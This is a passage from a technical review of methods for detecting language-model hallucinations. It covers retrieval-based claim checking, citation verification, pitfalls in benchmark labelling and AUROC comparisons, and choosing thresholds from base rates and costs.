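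Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model makes the wording self-contained, decides whether the claim is relevant, writes up to five queries, and gives a verdict on the results. This can take 13 model and search calls for one claim. SAFE's scoring formula also rewards answers for containing enough facts:

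P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

Here S is the number of supported claims, N is the number of claims checked, and K is the number of facts that a full answer should contain. The score is 0 if S is 0. With K set to 10, the Lindqvist biography has P = 0.67 and R = 0.4, so it scores 0.50. LongWiki uses the same formula with K set to 32. F1@K prevents a model from getting a high score by saying very little. However, it is less useful for detection, because adding true facts would raise the biography's score without correcting the birth year.

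Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both methods with human verdicts on 786 facts from biographies. Their annotators could use the whole internet. The researchers also tested their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and makes one Google search for each fact that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
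| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checked a single Wikipedia page. It rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page for Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography, doesn't mention who directed the film. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or irrelevant text, which may be why BAFE did better with only one search. The time given for SAFE is based on checking claims one after another, so running the checks in parallel would be faster but no cheaper.

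### Reducing the number of searches

Checking each claim separately is slow even with a simpler method. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls to check an average answer, which takes about 100 seconds. Their model uses each sentence as a search query, then extracts and judges all the claims in one pass. This makes the process 6.6 times faster.

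VeriFastScore's scores for whole answers correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's, but the two agreed less on single claims. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. It is therefore a better substitute for VeriScore when scoring whole answers than when finding the false claims in them.

Other systems search only when they are unsure. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which first judges claims without searching and skips the search where its confidence is high. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to group claims about the same person or thing and skip the search if it is highly confident about every claim in the group. The model writes short notes on the search results and can reuse these notes for later claims.

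They tested EAVer on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labeled answers. The table also includes FIRE, which keeps searching until it can judge a claim, and Claude Opus 4.8 without search. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over FaStFact-Bench and a second test set.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
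| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62% | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 65% | 47% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69% | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 72% | 42% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all the older search-based methods, most of which used GPT-4.1, so a stronger verifier can matter more than additional searches. But even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

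Skipping searches for high-confidence claims could let confident errors through. On the second test set, 15% of EAVer's verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong. However, when Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule on FaStFact-Bench, EAVer still accepted 36% of unsupported claims, even though searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer.

### Searching over several rounds

Research reports are harder to check than biographies because the evidence for one claim may be spread across a long paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFact-Eval, a checker for such reports. It reads the whole report for context and writes several search queries for a claim. It then summarises the documents it finds and uses follow-up questions to find details in each document that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

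On 621 claims from research reports, DeepFact-Eval was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and a similar checker, which rely mostly on snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% with GPT-4.1. About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been slightly more accurate than using any of these four checkers. VeriScore rejected 63% of the supported claims, often because it had failed to find the evidence. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported.

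DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, so a report with 200 claims would cost $232 to check. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $42 for the report, but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

Accurate labels were also hard to obtain. Huang and colleagues gave hidden test claims with known answers to specialists, who got 60.8% right when working alone. After reviewing evidence and arguments from a series of AI checkers, the specialists got 90.9% right. DeepFact-Eval was one of these checkers, so the final labels may favour its way of judging claims.

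### Checking citations

When an answer cites a source, a checker can look up that source directly. It has to confirm that the source exists, that the title and authors are correct, and that the text supports the claim.

Language models are poor judges of whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models with online search 100 references, half of them invalid, and reports an average accuracy of 38%, which is worse than guessing. The only model above 50% rejected nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. Retrieving the official record and comparing each field is safer. *CiteAudit* (2026) shows that this can reveal a wrong author on a real paper, an error that other tools had missed because the citation looked plausible.

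Even a database search may not show whether a citation is real. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) looked up 17,443 model-generated citations in two publication databases. Between 36% and 61% remained unresolved. An audit of 100 citations suggested that many of the unresolved ones were invented, but a real paper can be missing from both databases.

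A cited paper can exist and still not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that nearly all the papers cited by three models in biomedical answers existed. For DeepSeek-V4, however, a judge model found that the cited paper fully supported the claim in only 41% of cases, partially supported it in 46%, and did not support it at all in 13%. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

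Legal claims are similarly difficult to check. *GANDR* (2026) compares a legal citation checker with two law-trained annotators on a sample of 148 statements. The checker labeled each statement as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, and its label matched the annotators' label 45.8% of the time. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a statement lacked full support but disagreed about why, so the checker is more useful for flagging a statement than for explaining what is wrong with it.

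Citation checks alone can't establish whether an answer is true. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that some claims have no citation, and that a source can support a false claim. In Min and colleagues' data, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation isn't a good sign either. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet tests the full chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

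### How errors compound

A detector can fail at any step, so the whole process is less reliable than its parts. Suppose extraction works for 95% of claims, retrieval for 85% and verification for 90%. If failures are independent, all three steps succeed for

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.727,

or about 73% of claims. For a biography with six claims, the chance that every step succeeds for every claim is 0.727⁶, or about 15%.

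In practice, the steps tend to fail on the same claims, because an obscure claim may be hard both to search for and to judge. With these success rates, between 70% and 85% of claims could pass all three steps. The share is 70% if no two steps fail on the same claim, and 85% if the failures overlap as much as possible.

Improving the weakest step helps most. In the independent case, perfect extraction would raise the total only to 77%, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 86%.

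A failed step doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. If the search finds nothing about a false claim, a detector that flags every unsupported claim will still flag it. The same failure on a true claim causes a false alarm. A detector with poor retrieval can therefore look good at catching hallucinations because it rejects every claim it finds no evidence for.

### "Contradicted" and "no evidence found"

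In the Lindqvist example, the birth year is probably wrong because the dictionary contradicts it. The search found nothing about the moss, so that claim may still be true. Many detectors label both claims "unsupported".

This matters because direct contradictions are rare. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For another 40%, the results didn't settle some part of the claim, and for 2.2% the evidence conflicted. VeriScore puts the nine contradicted claims in the same category as the other 135 unsupported ones.

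A detector that counts a claim as a hallucination whenever it finds no supporting evidence will wrongly flag true claims about obscure subjects. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about famous people and 100 about obscure people, and 80 in each group are true. A search finds support for 95% of the true claims about famous people, 30% of the true claims about obscure people, and none of the false claims. The detector would then wrongly flag 4 true claims about famous people and 56 about obscure people.

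| Subject | True claims supported | Claims flagged | Flagged claims that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous people | 76 | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Obscure people | 24 | 76 | 56 (74%) |

The model is equally accurate on both groups, but the share of its claims counted as supported is 76% for one and 24% for the other. This gap could explain part of the drop in ChatGPT's FActScore from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest, although models are also less accurate about rare people.

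Missing evidence is informative when we would expect a reliable source to mention the fact. One biography in Min and colleagues' data said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions this, which is a good reason to doubt it. But an actor could easily have given money to charity without their Wikipedia page mentioning it.

A detector should therefore report "contradicted" and "no evidence found" separately. The developer can then correct the contradicted claims, and search again or ask a person about the claims without evidence.

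### Stale, conflicting and unreliable sources

Alansari and Luqman warn that retrieval-based detectors are extremely sensitive to the quality of their sources. An old article may support the claim that someone holds an office they have since left. To avoid this error, the detector has to compare the date of the evidence with the time the claim refers to, because an article from 2022 can support "She was the minister in 2022" without showing that "She is the minister" is still true.

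Sources can also conflict, even within one page. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose table listed one award for the film *Kick*, while its text said that the film had brought several. The text cited a news article that didn't support it. A detector that stops at the first sentence that matches a claim would accept the wrong number.

Some apparent conflicts come from misreading the evidence. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a verifier can easily confuse the two years.

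Counting sources doesn't reliably settle a dispute, because ten websites may have copied the same mistake. A primary record, such as a court judgment or a museum's own catalogue, may be better evidence than many pages that repeat each other. Huang and colleagues note that a cited research paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so their checker also searches the wider literature.

### Problems that checking single claims can miss

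Claims that are each true can still mislead when combined. Suppose a biography says that Lindqvist joined the museum in 1905, that a fire destroyed its plant collection in 1906, and that she left the same year. Documents may support all three claims, but readers will probably infer that the fire was connected to her departure. A detector can catch this only if it also extracts and checks the implied claim. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may be unsuitable for text with intentional or implicit deception.

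Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. F1@K would not necessarily detect this omission because it counts facts without weighting them by importance. To detect it, a developer would need a list of points that the answer should cover.

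Available documents can't settle some claims, such as opinions, predictions, claims about private conversations and claims on which researchers disagree. DeepFact-Eval can review the scientific literature, but it can't run new experiments to settle questions the literature doesn't answer. Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check. There may be no source to cite for "No court has ruled on this question", and a search that finds no ruling proves little unless it covered all the relevant courts. In these cases, "can't determine" is a better verdict than "false".

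### Catching confident errors

The main advantage of retrieval is that documents provide evidence from outside the model. A page with the correct birthday can expose a wrong one, even if the model gives the same wrong date in every sample with high probability. Retrieval can also catch errors about events that happened after the model was trained.

Documents can greatly change a verifier's judgement. In FActScore's tests, ChatGPT accepted 82% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies when it judged from memory, but 48% when it had Wikipedia passages. The second figure is much closer to the 42.5% that humans accepted. *SAGE* (2025) also finds that judges without search often confirm wrong answers from their own memory.

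This advantage depends on finding a correct document and on the verifier relying on that document over what it learned in training. If most pages repeat a popular misconception, the detector will probably fail to flag it.

Retrieval is also slow. A check that takes 100 seconds may be reasonable for a report meant for publication, but not for most chat replies. If the answer contains private information, the developer also has to consider whether to send its claims to an outside search engine.

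### Checking against documents the model already had

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), comparing the answer with the documents the model was given can't reveal that the original search found the wrong ones.

Suppose the museum employed one Marta Lindqvist and a university employed another. A user asks where the botanist at the museum was born, but the search retrieves a page about the woman at the university, who was born in Gothenburg. The model answers "Gothenburg". A classifier that compares this answer with the retrieved page will label it as supported, because it is faithful to the page. A new search for "Marta Lindqvist, Norrvik Museum, birthplace" could find the right page, which would contradict the answer.

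The new search should differ from the original, because the same query in the same collection is likely to return the same wrong page. The detector can add more details from the user's question to the query, search another collection, or look for evidence against the answer. A developer can also check the answer against both the original documents and the new results. If the original documents support the answer but the new results contradict it, the error probably came from the original retrieval or its sources, and changing the language model is unlikely to fix it.

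## Testing a detector before trusting its score

A detector's published AUROC describes one model, one set of questions and one way of labelling the answers. A developer who changes any of these has to measure the detector again. A sound test has five steps:

1. Have the model that will go into use write fresh answers, with the prompt and settings it will have there.
2. Label the answers, and compare a sample of the labels with human judgement.
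3. Score the same answers with trivial baselines, such as answer length.
4. Test the detector on kinds of question that it didn't see in training.
5. Calculate confidence intervals, and compare detectors on the same answers.

### Fresh answers

Researchers often test detectors on stored answers because they are already labelled. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detectors on six datasets and argues that four of the datasets give the correct answer away. One of them, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer to each question with a wrong one from ChatGPT. In the paper's set-up, the model's input contains both answers, so a probe can score well by picking up similarities between texts without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

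DRIFT, a probe that uses the differences between a model's hidden states at several layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with the stored answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote new ones. HaluEval's questions are still usable, as long as the model answers them without seeing the stored answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built a baseline that uses only the similarity in wording between a wrong answer and the reference answer. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. These scores are harder to interpret than the fall in DRIFT's score. The published formula produces one number per question, so it's unclear from the formula how the correct and the wrong answer get different scores. The baseline also needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have.

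Stored answers cause another problem when a different model wrote them. Suppose an old model gave a wrong birthday and a newer one gives the right date in every sample. The newer model's semantic entropy is zero, which doesn't help detect the old model's error. In the PARALLAX tests on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, all 12 models had exactly 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers. These numbers would differ if each model had written its own answers, so the models probably all processed the same stored text. The low scores of many uncertainty-based detectors in this study therefore don't show that these detectors fail on a model's own answers.

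### Labels that match human judgement

Many studies label an answer by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. P is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and R is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and researchers often count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

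Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". P is 1/6 and R is 1, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "George Washington" and the model answers "George Clinton", the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this matters. They labelled the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. These are the AUROC figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct on NQ-Open:

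| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first, so the choice of label can change which detector a developer picks. Perplexity fell the furthest, by 31% of its original score. The paper reports the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions, perplexity scored 0.709 with one set of labels and 0.700 with the other.

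Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They judged that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini had marked as wrong. Each method found 96% of the wrong answers. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on typical answers. Across all answers to three question sets, GPT-4o-mini agreed with 63% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels for Mistral and 73% for Llama.

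Labelling errors can lower or raise a detector's score. If they are unrelated to the score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled "hallucinated" that are really correct, and b the share labelled "correct" that are really hallucinated. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

With a true AUROC of 0.80, a of 0.2 and b of 0.1, the measured figure is 0.71.

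Labeling errors that correlate with a detector's score can raise its AUROC. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong even when they are right, which raises the AUROC of any detector whose score rises with length. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new claims. With four repetitions, AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

A quick way to find bad labels is to check whether the model's accuracy is plausible. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on TruthfulQA and labelled answers by how many words they shared with the multiple-choice options. By these labels, two models with 3 billion parameters got 60% and 62% of the questions right, although published figures for such models are below 30%. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.59, which the paper attributes to the labels.

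The formula suggests that the labels explain only part of this. Suppose the true accuracy is 25% and the labels mark half of the wrong answers as correct. Then 62.5% of all answers would be labelled correct, which fits the reported figures, but 60% of those would really be wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still score 0.62 against these labels. The detectors probably also did worse on these questions, which invite misconceptions that a model may repeat in every sample.

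### Using a model to label answers

A model that compares meanings labels answers better than word overlap does, but its labels still need checking. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label answers for their OpenHalDet benchmark, giving it the question, the acceptable answers and, where available, known wrong answers. With these references, the model relies less on what it learned in training, but it may still mark a correct answer as wrong if it isn't among the acceptable ones. They labelled computer code the same way, although running the program on test cases would give more reliable labels.

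A test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues left such answers out. Under the first rule, a detector gets credit for recognising refusals, which are easy to spot without one.

A developer can have two people label a random sample of a few hundred answers and compare their labels with the labelling model's. This gives estimates of a and b and shows whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in long answers or in one subject. The sample has to be random because extra disputed cases would make the labelling model look worse than it is.

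### Answer length and other trivial baselines

Hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, even with labels that don't depend on word overlap. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that early errors lead to more. They tested length as a detector on three question sets, using GPT-4o-mini's labels and a prompt with five example answers. The average AUROC figures were:

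| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length of ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The word count of a single answer detected Mistral's hallucinations as well as EigenScore, which needs ten samples. Perplexity and semantic entropy were clearly better than length on Llama's answers, so length matches more complex detectors only for some models.

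EigenScore may partly measure answer length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral. A detector can reasonably use length if longer answers are more often wrong, but a developer has little reason to generate ten samples if the resulting score adds nothing to a word count. To check whether the score adds anything, the developer can group answers of similar length and calculate AUROC within each group.

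Another useful baseline is the number of words that several sampled answers have in common. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that this baseline averaged 0.69 across their datasets, against 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model and 0.62 for semantic entropy. Gabriel and Wang found a similar result on short answers, which makes it more likely that the entailment model often adds little. Word overlap still requires generating the extra samples, which takes most of the computation.

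### One comparison across many tasks

Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers and ran every detector on those same answers. For the sampling methods, they drew five more answers at temperature 1. The table shows AUROC for three detectors on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one each from the token-probability, sampling and probe families:

| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | SAPLMA |
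| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Applying scientific theorems | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Computer code | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

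The SAPLMA probe leads in five of the eight tasks but is the worst of the three methods on summaries and multilingual questions. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beats the other two in every task except the multilingual one. These results favour probes when developers have access to hidden states and labelled answers, but those working on summaries can't rely on the overall pattern.

The detectors' running times differ far more than their scores. Averaged over four datasets, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 examples and SAPLMA took 4.6. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer took 174 seconds, and most sampling methods took 434 to 444. SAR's reported time of 5.1 seconds is hard to believe, because SAR needs the same five extra answers as the other sampling methods. The probe that predicts semantic entropy took 453 seconds, but most of that time was spent on training samples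 and wouldn't recur.

None of the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet searches for documents. PARALLAX doesn't include a retrieval method either, and Mittal and Mittal excluded retrieval methods because they were studying models that run on a phone or laptop. A developer can't learn from these comparisons whether a search would catch more errors than a probe. To find out, the developer would have to run both on the same answers and count the cost of the searches.

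### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

In Li and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth, depending on the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report only 0.46 on RAGTruth for SAPLMA with Llama-3.3-70B, although the same method reached 0.91 on HaluBench. In their table of RAGTruth results, a detector that measures how hidden states vary across ten samples scored 0.78, and PRISM, another probe, scored 0.39. They don't explain these two exceptions to their statement that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance.

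One difference is who wrote the answers. Li and colleagues used new answers from each model they tested. RAGTruth's human labels apply to stored answers from older models, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably processing other models' text in the PARALLAX test. If so, the probe couldn't use the uncertainty of the model that made the error. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost only a little AUROC on other models' answers.

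The labels also differ. Under RAGTruth's human labels, a single unsupported passage counts against an answer. GPT-4o-mini labelled the new answers and may have missed such small errors, in which case a probe only had to find the more obvious ones.

The mix of tasks could matter just as much. About 35% of the original RAGTruth answers describe businesses, and roughly two-thirds of those contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% of the others. A detector that simply flagged every business description would have an AUROC of about 0.67. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may not have included the business descriptions. If the OpenHalDet sample did include them, its probes could have scored higher by recognising the task.

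Probes may owe part of their 0.91 score on HaluBench to the style of the wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the benchmark's answers as freely generated, but some of their results suggest that the wrong ones have recognisable wording. The text-similarity baseline scored 0.77 in their main table, though a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. DRIFT also scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training only on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on purpose.

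Researchers could settle the disagreement by having one model write new answers to the RAGTruth prompts, having people and GPT-4o-mini each label them, and calculating a probe's AUROC separately for each task.

### Questions unlike the training data

Li and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of a dataset and tested it on another 20% of the same dataset. This is a fair test for a developer whose users will ask the same kinds of questions. It also gives probes an advantage over perplexity and SelfCheckGPT, which were not trained, so SAPLMA's lead would probably shrink on unfamiliar questions.

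Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT on datasets it had not been trained on. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.56 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which means it tended to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones. They also found that about 250 labelled examples were enough to bring DRIFT and SAPLMA close to their best performance on TruthfulQA. A developer with the budget for more labels may therefore benefit more from labelling a new subject than from adding labels on the same one.

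A developer can test for this problem by leaving one subject out of training, testing on that subject, and repeating the process for each of the others. All the answers to one question should be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe can learn from the training answers that a question is difficult and use that to score the test answers.

The developer also has to make every choice about the detector before looking at the test labels, including whether a high score means "hallucinated" or "correct". In PARALLAX, the detector based on variation in hidden states had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, probably because models repeat popular misconceptions consistently. Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.73, but a developer who didn't know to do this would flag correct answers more often than hallucinated ones.

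Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose whether high or low values of each score indicated hallucination, so none of their AUROC figures is below 0.5. This makes weak detectors look better, especially on small datasets. Their test set for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had only 33 answers. If a third of these had one label and the rest had the other, a detector that guessed at random would score about 0.59 on average after this adjustment. The best of 16 independent random detectors would typically score above 0.7.

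### Confidence intervals and a reversed ranking

A common way to estimate the uncertainty in an AUROC is the bootstrap. The developer draws a new test set of the same size from the original answers, allowing repeats, and calculates AUROC again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Li and colleagues give these intervals for perplexity on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

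| Dataset | Test answers | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 1,964 | 0.83 | 0.81–0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.64 |
| HumanEval | 33 | 0.53 | 0.30–0.77 |

The HumanEval result is compatible with a detector that is useful, useless, or worse than chance. The TriviaQA interval is narrow, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test answers. New labels or another training run could change the score further.

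To compare two detectors, the developer should score the same resampled answers with both and calculate an interval for the difference. Their separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is reliably better, because both may fail on the same answers. Overlap doesn't show that they are equally good either, since the test may be too small to reveal a difference.

Mittal and Mittal claim that the ranking of detectors reversed between two small models. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in compressed versions that can run on a laptop, and gave each one 200 TriviaQA questions. By their labels, Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen only 5. The token margin is a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The AUROC figures, with 95% intervals, were:

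| Detector | Llama, 12 correct | Qwen, 5 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap with samples | 0.836 (0.75–0.91) | 0.873 (0.77–0.97) |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.723 (0.54–0.88) | 0.856 (0.72–0.96) |
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.57–0.84) | 0.887 (0.82–0.95) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.50–0.86) | 0.892 (0.80–0.96) |

Semantic entropy ranked last of the four detectors for Llama and first for Qwen, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.80. With only four detectors, a reversal at least this strong would occur by chance about 17% of the time (in 4 of the 24 possible orders).

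The ranking of detectors on Qwen depends on only 5 correct answers. Pairing each with each of the 195 wrong answers gives 975 pairs, and the gap of 0.036 between the best and worst detectors amounts to about 35 of them. Each correct answer belongs to 195 pairs, so the best detector could become the worst if it scored one correct answer differently. The results therefore don't show that the ranking reverses between models. They also don't establish Mittal and Mittal's suggestion, based on overlapping intervals, that word overlap is as good as semantic entropy.

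The accuracy figures of 6% and 2.5% are also suspiciously low, even for smaller, compressed models. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered more than half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. The labels for the smaller models relied on matching words, so they may have rejected correct answers written in full sentences. If so, the detectors were partly separating short answers from long ones.

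The paper's advice to test a detector again on each new model is still sound, though Janiak and colleagues' perplexity results for Llama and Mistral are better evidence for it. The test needs enough answers of whichever kind is rarer, correct or hallucinated. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.80 is about ±0.06 with 100 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, and about ±0.02 with 1,000 of each. If a model really got only 2.5% of its answers right, a developer would need about 4,000 questions to collect 100 correct answers. It would take less work to include easier questions that resemble those the model's users will ask.

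## Choosing, combining and setting thresholds

A detector that passes these tests still only produces a score. The developer has to decide which detector to run, what score should flag an answer, and what happens to flagged answers.

### Which family to try first

| Situation | Try first | Cost | Characteristic miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual answers | Token probabilities, such as first-token confidence | Almost none | Wrong answers with high probability |
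| Long reports | Retrieval, claim by claim | From a few cents per answer to over $1 per claim | Errors that the sources repeat, and omissions |
| Summaries of a supplied document | A trained classifier that reads the document and the summary | Seconds or less per summary | Errors in the document itself, and claims that depend on several passages |
| Reasoning | A probe on the hidden states, or repeated solutions if the model is closed | Labelled answers for the probe, or several full solutions per problem | For a probe, errors in unfamiliar subjects; for repeated solutions, the same mistake every time |
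| Text-only access | Repeated samples | Five to ten extra answers | The same error in every sample |

The recommendation for reasoning is the least certain because, in Li and colleagues' tests, the SAPLMA probe did no better than SelfCheckGPT on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to math word problems.

Bouchard and Chauhan suggest starting with what the API allows. If it doesn't return token probabilities, the choice depends on how long users can wait, since sampling several answers is slow. They suggest a language-model judge as a faster alternative, but on four of their six datasets, removing the answers the judge doubted barely improved accuracy.

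### What a flag means when hallucinations are rare

The share of answers that are hallucinated is called the base rate. It has a large effect on how many flags are right. Take a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, and run it on 1,000 answers:

| Hallucinated answers | Caught | Correct answers flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
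| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 230 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 400 | 320 | 120 | 440 | 73% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, and its AUROC would be the same. With only 50 hallucinations, though, there are 950 correct answers to flag by mistake, and a fifth of them outnumber the 40 real catches. If r is the share of hallucinations caught, f the share of correct answers flagged and π the base rate, then

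share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

At the 5% base rate, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations can flag only about 4% of correct answers if half of its flags are to be right. Few of the detectors covered so far come close to that.

Many benchmarks contain far more hallucinations than a good model produces in use, so the share of flags that are correct may be much higher in a published test than in practice. The developer can estimate the base rate by checking a random sample of answers from the system in use, and should repeat this when the model changes. If an update cuts hallucinations from 40% to 5%, most flags will become false alarms even though the detector works as well as before.

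### Setting the threshold from costs

Let M be the cost of a missed hallucination, over and above the cost of catching it, and F the cost of a false alarm. If the detector gives a calibrated probability p that the answer is hallucinated, leaving the answer alone has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm wastes $1 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $19, the developer should flag any output with a probability of hallucination above 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes cost the same.

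Most detector scores aren't calibrated, so it is safer to try several thresholds on labelled answers and add up the costs at each one. The table shows this for 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, where each false alarm costs $1. The middle row shows the detector from the previous example.

| Threshold | Hallucinations missed | Correct answers flagged | Cost if a miss costs $5 | If $20 | If $100 |
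| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2 | 475 | $485 | $515 | $675 |
| Middle | 10 | 190 | $240 | $390 | $1,190 |
| High | 25 | 38 | $163 | $538 | $2,538 |

Each of the three thresholds is the cheapest for one of the costs. Having no detector is sometimes cheaper than using any of them. If a miss cost only $1, ignoring all 50 hallucinations would cost $50, while even the high threshold would cost $63.

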